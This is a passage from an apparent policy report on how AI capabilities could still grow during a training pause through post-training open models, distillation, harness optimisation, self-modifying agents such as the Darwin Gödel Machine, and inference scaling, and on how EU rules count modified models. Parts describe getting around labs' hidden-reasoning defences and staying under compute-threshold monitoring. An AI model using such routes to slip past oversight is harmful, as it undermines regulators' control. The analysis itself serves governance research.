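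Despite this success, Cursor did not continue with K2.5. In the same announcement, it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, using ten times more total computation. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* gave a figure of ten to twenty times and said the model would be about as large as the Opus and GPT models. This model was probably Grok 4.5, which came out in July. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026), Cursor described Grok 4.5 as its most powerful model yet and the first it had built for more than software engineering.

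Cursor had other reasons to want its own base, including the criticism over Kimi and sudden access to one of the world's largest data centres. Dataconomy (2026) reported that Cursor had also said in March that it would eventually do full pretraining. But Cursor had just trained an open base with more than five times the computation originally used to build it, and it still expected a larger model to bring a major leap. A pause on large runs would have left Cursor with Composer 2.5 and whatever more RL could add.

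### INTELLECT-3: an openly documented run

Cursor keeps its data and weights private, so outsiders can't check or repeat its work. Prime Intellect, a start-up that builds tools for open AI development, published the weights, code and training tasks of a smaller project. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team of 22 started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token.

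The whole project, including trial runs, used 512 NVIDIA H200 chips for two months. That is at most 740,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1.5 million at two dollars an hour and is around five times the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for R1. One RL update took 480 chips about 25 minutes, during which the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems. Three quarters of those chips generated answers, and the rest adjusted the weights.

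Before RL, the team fine-tuned the base on about 217 billion tokens of examples, mostly public reasoning texts that NVIDIA and others had generated with DeepSeek-R1-0528. By the rule of thumb used for DeepSeek-V3, this fine-tuning took only about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, because others had already generated the texts.

| Model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, Zhipu's own post-training | 82.0 | 61.5 | 73.3 | 73.9 |
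| INTELLECT-3 | 88.0 | 69.3 | 74.4 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, source of much of the data | 73.4 | 62.5 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
| GLM-4.6, over three times larger | 90.3 | 73.0 | 78.8 | 83.1 |

INTELLECT-3 beat Zhipu's finished version of the same base by six to eight points on competition maths (AIME 2025), programming (LiveCodeBench) and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), and by one point on doctoral-level science. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so six points there is about two problems. The gain over the untouched base would be larger, but the gain over Zhipu's finished version is more informative about a pause, because it shows what a second group could add after the developer had done its own work. Zhipu's next model, GLM-4.6, scored higher than INTELLECT-3 on all four tests.

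Rewards and scores were still rising when the run ended, and Senghaas and colleagues expected more gains from continuing it. The curves of Khatri and colleagues suggest caution about how long those gains would last. The shared training tasks may be the more lasting contribution, since a lack of good tasks stops many outsiders from using their chips on RL.

### A thousand examples

The cheapest outside fine-tunes mostly copy a stronger model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to turn an ordinary open model into a reasoning model. They collected about 59,000 questions, mostly mathematical, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then threw out every question that either of two Qwen models could solve and picked 1,000 of the rest across 50 fields, favouring questions with longer reasoning.

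Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. That price excludes the calls to Gemini and the team's other experiments. The examples contain 4.7 million tokens and the model went through them five times, so the run used roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than half as much as Toolformer.

Fine-tuning raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. A majority vote among up to 64 answers from the original model still scored lower than the fine-tuned model. The team then raised the score further with budget forcing, which controls how long the model reasons. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software replaces the end marker with the word "Wait", and the model continues, often finding a mistake. Repeating this raised the score to 56.7%, but the gains flattened by the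 sixth time, and too many repetitions sent the model into loops.

The training data mattered a great deal. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen questions gave a score of 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and gave 53.3%, one more problem out of 30 than the model trained on the 1,000 carefully selected questions solved under the same conditions. A week after the first release, the team kept those selected questions but replaced Gemini's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's. The score on the 2025 AIME, which came out after s1, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Budget forcing did not improve the new model's score on either year's AIME, so part of its earlier benefit there may have come from compensating for weaker examples. It still raised the model's score on GPQA Diamond from 60.6% to 63.6%.

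The base model contributed even more. Muennighoff and colleagues think that a few million tokens can't teach a model to reason, and that the fine-tuning activates an ability Qwen acquired in pretraining. Only about 54% of Gemini's 1,000 solutions were correct, which fits this explanation, since the model seems to learn the habit of working through a problem more than the mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates the view that reasoning is latent in pretrained weights. If so, low-cost fine-tuning can mostly produce these gains only once per base model, and newer open models already have them from their developers' reasoning training.

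### RL on a small budget

Small RL runs cost more than s1 but are still affordable for an individual. *TherapyGym* (2026), a project to train therapy chatbots, itemises the cost of a run on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The run used four NVIDIA B200 chips for four hours and 23 minutes, which cost about $110. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model, judged nearly 18,000 practice conversations for about $576, and a third model that played the patients cost up to $20. The total was about $700, most of it for Claude's judging. A closed model can guide an open one this way without writing any of its training examples.

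*Budget Internalization* (2026) shows what RL can do to a model of this size and how misleading a single score can be. It trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit on answer length, then tested it with higher and lower limits.

| Limit on answer length (tokens) | Original Qwen3.5-4B | After RL with a 4,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.1% | 35.9% |
| 8,000 | 7.8% | 44.3% |
| 16,000 | 38.9% | 47.6% |
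| 64,000 | 78.3% | 48.2% |

With a limit of 4,000 tokens, RL raised the score from 1.1% to 35.9%. With a limit of 64,000, the original model solved 78.3%, far more than the trained model ever did. RL had taught the model to finish quickly, so it wrote about 5,000 tokens even when allowed 64,000, while the original wrote about 27,000. The training is a real improvement for a company that pays for every token, but it lowered the best score the model could reach.

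Other cheap projects report much higher final scores. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) describes VibeThinker, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 74.4% on AIME 2025 after $7,800 of fine-tuning and RL. DeepScaleR, an earlier model of the same size, cost $4,500 and scored 31.5%. Both used nearly 4,000 GPU-hours, though VibeThinker had newer chips. The 43-point difference must come mostly from the starting weights, data and method, and only a little from computation. During a pause, people would keep improving the data and method, but not the starting weights.

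*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues from experiments on small models that RL selects among abilities the base model already has. The Qwen3.5-4B result is a clear example. Cursor's best-of-several scores are the strongest evidence against this, and the difference may come from scale and the kind of task.

### Learning from a frozen frontier

All these cheap projects, except some of the RL runs, depend on a stronger model. If a pause stopped closed labs from training but left their models on sale, distillation would continue. Its benefits would shrink as open models approached their teachers, because a student learns most from problems that the teacher can solve and the student can't.

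A student model usually scores below its teacher. Gemini scored 60.0% on AIME 2024, and its student s1 scored 56.7%. The version of s1 that learned from R1 scored 50.0% on the 2025 exam, compared with 70.0% for R1. But INTELLECT-3 beat R1-0528, the source of much of its data, on maths, programming and general knowledge, though it scored lower on doctoral-level science. INTELLECT-3 had a different base model and further RL on problems with checkable answers. So imitation alone does not take a student past its teacher, but RL can where a program can verify the result.

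The best estimate of how much such learning helps is for Chinese laboratories, which publish most of the strong open weights. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that they were six to seven months behind the American frontier, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The second figure builds on an analysis by IFP, an American think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of around 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

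ChinaTalk suspects that the real benefit is larger and calls it "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Followers also copy proven methods and buy training tasks and data a few months after the leaders did, at much lower prices. Some of these benefits would end soon after a freeze, because the leaders would stop revealing which large runs are worth doing, but others, such as cheaper data, would last longer.

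These numbers suggest a rough timetable for a pause that bound only the closed American laboratories. If Chinese laboratories kept their pace, they would reach the frozen American frontier in six or seven months with full access to American models and ideas, and in 13 or 14 months without it. Distillation would therefore save them about half a year, but only once. After catching up, they would have to advance with their own computing power and methods.

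The timetable is uncertain because it is based on a period when the teacher models kept improving. ChinaTalk also thinks the American lead may be about two months longer than public releases suggest, since American laboratories hold back finished models. If a pause also stopped large pretraining runs in China, the calculation would no longer apply. Chinese laboratories could still distil into their existing base models, but those models' weaknesses, such as DeepSeek-V3's poor factual recall, would be much harder to remove.

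Closed laboratories are already trying to cut off this source of growth by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90% to 99% drop in the data distillers collect. OpenAI says testers who tried to recover hidden reasoning succeeded less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. Researchers have already trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly.

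Coding is the hardest field to protect from distillation. An agent's actions, such as editing files and running tests, happen on the customer's computer, so they can't be hidden. A follower can collect these actions, keep the ones that led to working code and add its own RL. Anthropic says that MiniMax, a Chinese laboratory, focused on agentic coding in a campaign that made up 13 million of the 16 million suspicious Chinese exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February. If AI research is mostly software work, as ChinaTalk argues, distillation would remain most effective in the field that a pause is most meant to slow.

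### What different budgets buy

Someone with a laptop and a few thousand dollars can run a model of a few billion parameters at home and rent chips to train it. They can copy a reasoning style, as s1 did, or make a small model better at one narrow task. They can't retrain the strongest open models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The effect on the frontier would be small, but nobody could monitor this training, since a run like s1 uses about 1/20,000 of the 10²³ FLOP that a draft treaty allows for post-training.

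A start-up with one or two million dollars can match or slightly beat a developer's own post-training of a medium-sized model, as Prime Intellect did. It needs a few hundred chips for a couple of months, and it saves a lot if others have published training tasks and reasoning texts. A pause would probably increase the number of such projects, because companies could no longer wait for a better base model to be released.

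With tens of millions of dollars, a company can bring an open base model close to the best closed models in one field. Composer also needed Cursor's existing product, in which to train the model, engineers whose real requests served as tests, and the capacity to run hundreds of thousands of isolated copies of software projects at once. Few companies have all of this for coding, and perhaps none has it yet for fields such as laboratory science, where checking an attempt can take days. A run like Composer 2's needs thousands of chips for months, so a regulator could find it if the rules covered post-training.

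## Better results from unchanged weights: agent software, tools and longer running

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark on the same day. The weights were identical, and the difference came from the harness, the software around the model. Cursor and Prime Intellect improved released models by training them further. Someone who can't afford that, or isn't allowed to do it during a pause, can still write a better harness or pay for the model to work longer.

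### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but it loses its hidden reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) adds that this harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record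 gets too long, it summarises it (compaction) instead of dropping the oldest moves.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
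| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The higher-scoring runs also cost less. A model that loses its reasoning between moves has to work out the game again before each one, which raises the cost.

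ARC Prize compares models by their Standard scores because every company's model gets the same minimal interface there. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

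OpenAI had already tested the two memory settings on Sol. On the benchmark's public games, the settings raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it wrote by a factor of six. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

These jumps reflect an ability that OpenAI's products already had and the Standard harness had hidden, not capability growth that would continue during a pause. OpenAI trains its models with access to their past reasoning and already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, so its customers gained nothing when ARC Prize switched them on. New weights also raised scores more than the change of harness did. In the Standard harness, moving from Sol to Astra added 55 points, while changing the harness added 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra.

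A third setup comes closer to real growth, because a model that writes its own tools needs less help from a human engineer. In an experimental harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code, and it built a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, a third to predict where the patrols would move and a fourth to check those predictions against what happened.

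### Three models and a panel of judges

Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a system that beat every model it used, without training anything. An outsider could do the same kind of work during a pause. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the result on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the same series. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed.

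The system collects up to 29 attempts at each puzzle, 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts treat the puzzle as text, some as a picture, and some as a programming problem in which the model writes code that turns one grid into the other. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and each picks the two answers it rates most likely to be correct. If the first eight attempts largely agree, the system skips the rest to save money.

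On ARC Prize's private puzzles, Land's system solved 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone, at the reasoning setting Land used, solved 52.9% at $1.90, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% at $2.40. Gemini 3 had no directly comparable entry, but the company Poetiq had reached 54.0% with its own harness around Gemini 3 Pro, at $30.57 per puzzle.

Presenting the puzzles in different forms helped because each form suits different problems. On a puzzle that requires magnifying a small region of the grid, seven of the ten attempts that worked from a picture succeeded, compared with one of the eight text attempts and none of the eleven programs. Only programs solved another puzzle, which requires tracing the edges of a shape.

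Land tuned the system on public puzzles, where it scored 76.1%, so the private score suggests little overfitting. It also solved 94.5% of the private puzzles in the older ARC-AGI-1, which he had not used in development. He expects the advantage of such systems to shrink, because models released after his submission had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. If a pause prevented stronger base models from arriving, an expensive combination of existing models would keep its lead for longer, and more people would have a reason to build one.

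### An agent that rewrote its own software

Land designed his system himself, with AI assistance. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, automates the design work. It started from a deliberately simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files.

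The agent reads the logs of its own failed tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the modified agent on ten programming tasks, on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on up to 200 if it does well. Every working version goes into an archive, from which the system picks the next agent to modify. It favours agents with high scores and agents with few descendants, so weak versions can still be picked. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their own parents.

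After 80 rounds, the agent fixed 50.0% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%, which was about as good as the best open-source agent designed by people. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent could now view selected lines of a file and replace a short piece of text without rewriting the whole file. It also made several attempts and had a model choose the best, so part of the gain came from using more computation per task.

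The low starting point makes the gains look larger than anyone could repeat, since an engineer in 2026 would begin with a mature harness. Agents that companies had built privately were still ahead of this one. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and a significant sum in model fees. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications throughout, the gains tapered off early, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. Even so, the weights limit the whole process, since the model is never trained further. *Self-Harness* (2026) uses a similar loop, in which a fixed model sorts its own failures into patterns and proposes small edits to its harness.

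### Harnesses for open-weight models

Claude and GPT models are closed, so their owners could withdraw them during a pause. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), Yang, Zhao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested the same idea on small open-weight models that a company can run on its own machines. They chose seven office and programming tasks, such as approving budget requests, checking attendance records and writing tests for websites. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the records of a small model's failures and had it edit the harness, keeping the changes that raised the score. Each search cost at most $20, and they ran three for each pairing of task and model, for a total of $1,260.

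| Model | Score, generic harness | Score, optimised harness | Cost per task, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 31.4% | 80.2% | $0.071 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 26.9% | 74.8% | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3, 8 billion | 9.5% | 25.0% | $0.099 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, for comparison | 89.7% | not tested | $1.735 |

Gemma's score on budget approval rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above Gemini's. The new harness hid most of the available tools and spelled out the procedure step by step. It also blocked Gemma from sending the same message to the same person twice, which had been trapping it in loops. In effect, the stronger model solved the task once and wrote its solution into the software, so the weaker model only had to follow it.

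Optimising the harness works when a task repeats. Yang and colleagues created versions of two tasks with fewer or more distinct workflows, and the score with an optimised harness fell from 89.1% in the least varied version to 68.0% in the most varied. On rewriting code in unfamiliar projects, where every request differs, Qwen gained less than two points and Ministral lost almost two. The model also needs enough ability to start with. Ministral scored zero on two tasks both before and after its harness was optimised.

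A large gain in a model's single-attempt score can also hide a smaller gain in the range of problems it can solve. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the chip company FuriosaAI and two universities, used pass@k to study this for harnesses, as Yue and colleagues had for reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 5 designed the harnesses, and the models using them included OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3.

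In a test of naming the criminal charges in Chinese legal cases, an optimised harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt score by 25 points, putting it 16 points ahead of the six-times-larger GPT-OSS-120B in its original harness. But with 64 attempts per case, the smaller model solved 56 of 100 cases with the new harness and 53 with the old one, while the larger model solved 60. Most of the single-attempt gain came from solving the same cases more often.

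Optimising the harness helped more when the model had to look for information. One question in a test of multi-step research depended on the producer of the film *Blow Out*, George Litto. The original harness repeated the question as its second search, and the model never found the page about Litto in 128 attempts. The optimised harness instead searched for his name, which the first search had turned up. It reached the page in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122. The optimised harness made the question solvable by finding a document the model had lacked, rather than by giving it a new skill.

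Hard problems benefited least. On the hardest questions in the same test, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% within 128 attempts in its original harness and between 70.7% and 73.2% in the optimised ones. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 78.1%. When Kim and colleagues repeated the search with more hard questions included, the single-attempt score rose by another two points, but the model still solved no more of the hard questions within 128 attempts. On hard tasks in AppWorld, where a model operates simulated phone apps, the optimised harnesses raised coverage from 82.5% to as much as 92.1%, but giving the same model a higher reasoning setting did just as well.

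### How much carries over

Whether a harness works with other models and benchmarks seems to depend on what it contains. The Darwin Gödel Machine had mostly developed general tools for editing code, and these helped other models too. The evolved agent raised the share of bugs fixed from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 23.0% to 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini. In the original harness, Claude 3.7 did no better than Claude 3.5, so a bare harness can hide almost all the progress between two models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, but the one evolved on Polyglot added less than five points on SWE-bench.

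*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a successor, reports a similar transfer. Its agent was optimised with GPT-5 mini, then run with GPT-5 on another version of SWE-bench, where it matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents.

Harnesses built around one task transfer poorly to others. Kim and colleagues moved their text-classification harness to three new datasets and supplied it with examples from each. Its success rate within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than that of the original simple harness. One of the failures can be traced to the harness's code, which allowed several answers whenever a task had many possible labels. That suits legal cases with more than one charge, but one of the new datasets, of banking questions, required exactly one answer.

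Yang and colleagues found that each small model also fails differently. Ministral had trouble with the file-editing tools, while Qwen sometimes wrote its tool calls in the wrong format, so they recommend repeating the search for every new model. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), a harness optimised with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5's score on a test of general assistant tasks from 30.0% to 35.6%. A harness from another automatic method, also run with Opus, raised it by 0.2 points. *Harness-Zero* (2026) adds that a company with many specialised harnesses must pay to maintain them and choose among them, because the improvements never become part of the model.

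These studies suggest that during a pause, open models would improve a lot at routine work and much less at the frontier. A company that automates the same task thousands of times recovers the cost of a $20 search after 13 runs on average, according to Yang and colleagues. A harness does little for a researcher who wants an open model to do something no model can do yet, unless the obstacle is access to information or a clumsy tool.

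### Many attempts and a reliable checker

A user can also get better results from fixed weights by letting the model reason for longer, as in s1, or by running many attempts in parallel and selecting one.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem 5% of the time, and a computer can check an answer perfectly. The model's pass@50, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts, is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the user runs the attempts one at a time and stops at the first success, they pay for about 18 of the 50 on average.

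Without a checker, the user has 50 answers, of which two or three are probably right, and no way to tell which. An answer picked at random still has a 5% chance of being right. Suppose an imperfect checker accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. In each attempt, the chance of a right answer that passes is 5%, and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is 9.5%. An accepted answer is right about 34% of the time, and making 500 or 5,000 attempts doesn't improve this. For accepted answers to be right 90% of the time, the checker would have to accept fewer than about 0.6% of wrong answers.

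The formula also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of the others. That assumption fails when a model can't solve some problems at all. If an average success rate of 5% means 10% on half of the problems and zero on the rest, 50 attempts solve about half of the problems instead of 92%. If the model always solves one problem in 20 and never the others, further attempts add nothing. In Kim and colleagues' test on predicting the ingredients of chemical reactions, 64 attempts at each problem produced no correct answer for 68 of 100 problems, even with the optimised harness.

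Land's records show both problems. His public puzzles contained 167 test grids, and the system solved 128 of them. For 22 of the failures, every attempt was wrong, even though the attempts came from three companies' models and used different forms of the puzzle. For the other 17, at least one attempt was right but the judges chose something else.

The attempts often made the same errors. On one grid, 12 attempts gave the same wrong answer, eight gave a second wrong answer and one was correct. A majority vote would have failed, but the judges compared the reasoning, saw that the attempts disagreed only about what happens at the edge of the grid, and used their two guesses to cover both possibilities. Over the whole test, the judges solved seven more grids than a majority vote would have. On another grid, all eight of the first attempts made the same simplifying assumption, so the system treated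 their agreement as confidence and stopped early with the wrong answer.

Extra attempts therefore help most in fields where answers can be checked easily and strictly, such as programming with good tests or mathematics with proofs that a computer can verify. Some cybersecurity work is similar, because an attempt to break into a test system either succeeds or fails, though failed attempts against real targets can alert a defender. There is no quick way to check whether a business plan is sound or a long experiment is well designed. In any field, no number of attempts supplies a skill that the model lacks.

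### What ten times the spending buys

Prices allow a rough estimate of how much extra inference improves results. The table uses the ARC-AGI-2 results that Land collected in early 2026 and Toby Ord's 2025 reading of OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models. The last column converts each gain into points per tenfold increase in cost or, for Ord's figures, in inference compute.

| Change | Increase | Score before and after | Points per tenfold increase |
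|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, from high to extra-high reasoning | 1.4 times, $1.39 to $1.90 | 43.3% to 52.9% | about 70 |
| From GPT-5.2 extra-high to GPT-5.2 Pro | 8.3 times, $1.90 to $15.72 | 52.9% to 54.2% | about 1 |
| From GPT-5.2 extra-high to Land's system | 20.5 times, $1.90 to $38.99 | 52.9% to 72.9% | about 15 |
| OpenAI's reasoning models on AIME | about 100 times | 20% to 80% | about 30 |

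Spending is an imperfect measure of token use, because prices vary between models and some of the money may go to work the system can't use. Unreliable access to GPT-5.2 inflated Land's bill. In the public run, 84% of his requests to the model failed, and he thinks the private run was at least as bad. He considers the $19.69 per puzzle he paid on the public set more representative, and at that price the gain would be nearly 20 points per tenfold increase in spending.

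The trend in the first row can't continue for long, since 70 points per tenfold increase would soon take the model past 100%. The second row shows how quickly the gains from one way of spending can run out. Land got further by paying for different kinds of attempts and for judges, so the return depends on how well the harness uses the money. A human panel still did better for less money, solving every puzzle for $17 each, with a puzzle counted as solved if at least two people got it.

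More reasoning can lower the total cost. In the Standard harness, Astra cost about half as much at maximum reasoning effort as with none, and in the Provider Adapter it cost a quarter less. Thinking longer before a move probably helped it avoid many wasted moves.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft treaty, reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests as much as they would have with 10 times the training compute. Part of that gain comes from the reasoning training that makes long answers useful, so someone who only runs an older open model for longer can't expect all of it.

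### Ord's argument about compute thresholds

Inference scaling weakens the link between training computation and capability that thresholds rely on. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference that serves users from inference that a laboratory uses to train its next model.

In the first case, a model trained below a threshold can perform like one trained above it if the user pays enough for each answer. The threshold then no longer separates dangerous systems from harmless ones. Ord originally wrote that this could derail governance through training thresholds. The revised report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), says more cautiously that it could "potentially undermine" measures that rely on such thresholds.

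He also expects some effects that would help a regulator. If a model needs a lot of computation per answer to perform at its best, stolen or downloaded weights are less useful to someone without the chips to run it well. Open weights would matter somewhat less, and the first models to match human experts would have a smaller effect, because only a few people could afford to use them at that level. Kimi K3.1 Pro is consistent with this, since it needs far more than a consumer machine even for ordinary use.

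In the second case, the laboratory uses a lot of computation to have a model produce good answers, then trains the model to give answers of that quality directly. The improved model produces better answers still, and the cycle repeats. Ord says the effects could range from a revival of pretraining to a form of recursive self-improvement. DeepSeek did something like one round of this cycle when it trained R1 on its predecessors' successful solutions. Generating the answers is inference, so a pause that covered only training would miss most of the computation and might apply only to the final fine-tuning, which can be very small.

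*Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing training-compute thresholds and found that none attaches any duty to inference. It also cites a list of ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a threshold, one of which is spending more on inference than would otherwise be efficient.

### If the training chips switch to inference

A pause would leave companies with many chips they had bought for training. At the start of 2025, an estimated 280,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 processors were available for training and experiments. Moving all of these to serving users would have increased its inference capacity to about 2.3 times its previous level. If scores rise 15 to 30 points with each tenfold increase in inference compute, using the extra capacity for longer answers would have produced a one-time gain of 5 to 11 points. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a company would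 also want the chips for reinforcement learning unless the pause banned that too.

The chips freed by the pause would affect how much work models do more than how well they do it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, while running it takes only a few. If one copy needed eight, a training cluster of 100,000 could run 12,500 copies, each serving many requests at once. Some copies could search for better harnesses, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, or for more efficient training methods to use when the pause ended. For this reason Barnett, who works at MIRI, worries most about models that can automate AI research, since they could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone.

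He suggests that a dangerous amount of inference scaling might need so much computation that people could do it only on large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring under the regime he proposes. He would let people keep running existing models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous. He doesn't claim that his answer on inference scaling is certain, and he says that governments may have to monitor inference if running models for longer makes them dangerous.

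The answer works for capabilities that need an enormous number of attempts or a very quick result, but it is weaker for the rest because independent attempts don't need fast connections between chips. If one attempt takes an hour on a small cluster, 50 attempts take about two days there, and 1,000 take six weeks. Ten hidden clusters would finish the 1,000 in about four days. Someone in a hurry would clearly need a site that is hard to hide only at around 100,000 attempts, which would take one small cluster more than 11 years. At the $2 an hour used in earlier estimates, Land's $39 per puzzle would buy about 20 hours on a single processor, though the computation behind a company's prices isn't public.

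This kind of monitoring misses better harnesses entirely, since a harness can raise a score without using more computation. Qwen's optimised harness cost less to run than the generic one. Barnett's regime would also restrict research that increases general AI capabilities, which could cover a project like the Darwin Gödel Machine. But it could hardly detect a $20 search that adapts an open model to one task, so its effectiveness depends heavily on which weights are already public when it starts. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to become so, and he considers the release of such a model almost impossible to reverse.

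## How existing laws count training done on someone else's model

No law in force in December 2026 pauses AI training, but officials in Europe, California and New York have already had to decide when a modified model counts as a new one and who is responsible for it. Anyone drafting a pause that covers post-training would have to answer the same questions.

To compare how the laws count this training, suppose a company downloads an open model that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about as much as DeepSeek-V3, and post-trains it for a commercial product. The post-training might add 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP (the estimate for R1's reinforcement learning), 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (which would cost a little over $2 million at V3's chip efficiency), or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP (the rough estimate for Cursor's work on Composer 2).

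### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the market under their own name. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible after somebody else fine-tunes the model. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, addressed this in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

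A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the kind of large-scale risk the Act associates with the most advanced models. The Commission uses compute as the indicator of such a change, so the modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in the example.

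The rule doesn't apply to the original developer. The Commission considers a model's life to start with the large pretraining run, and it counts anything the developer does to the model afterwards as part of the same model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 would therefore probably count as one model, as would Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. The developer must still keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

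In the example, the company takes on no provider duties if it adds 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 5% of the original compute. If it adds 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 40%, it becomes a provider, but only for its own changes. It must then document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The original developer remains responsible for the original model.

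If the company publishes its model under a free and open licence, it doesn't need the documentation or the representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and data summary. The Commission interprets this exemption strictly. A licence that requires large commercial users to sign a separate agreement, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's does, probably wouldn't qualify.

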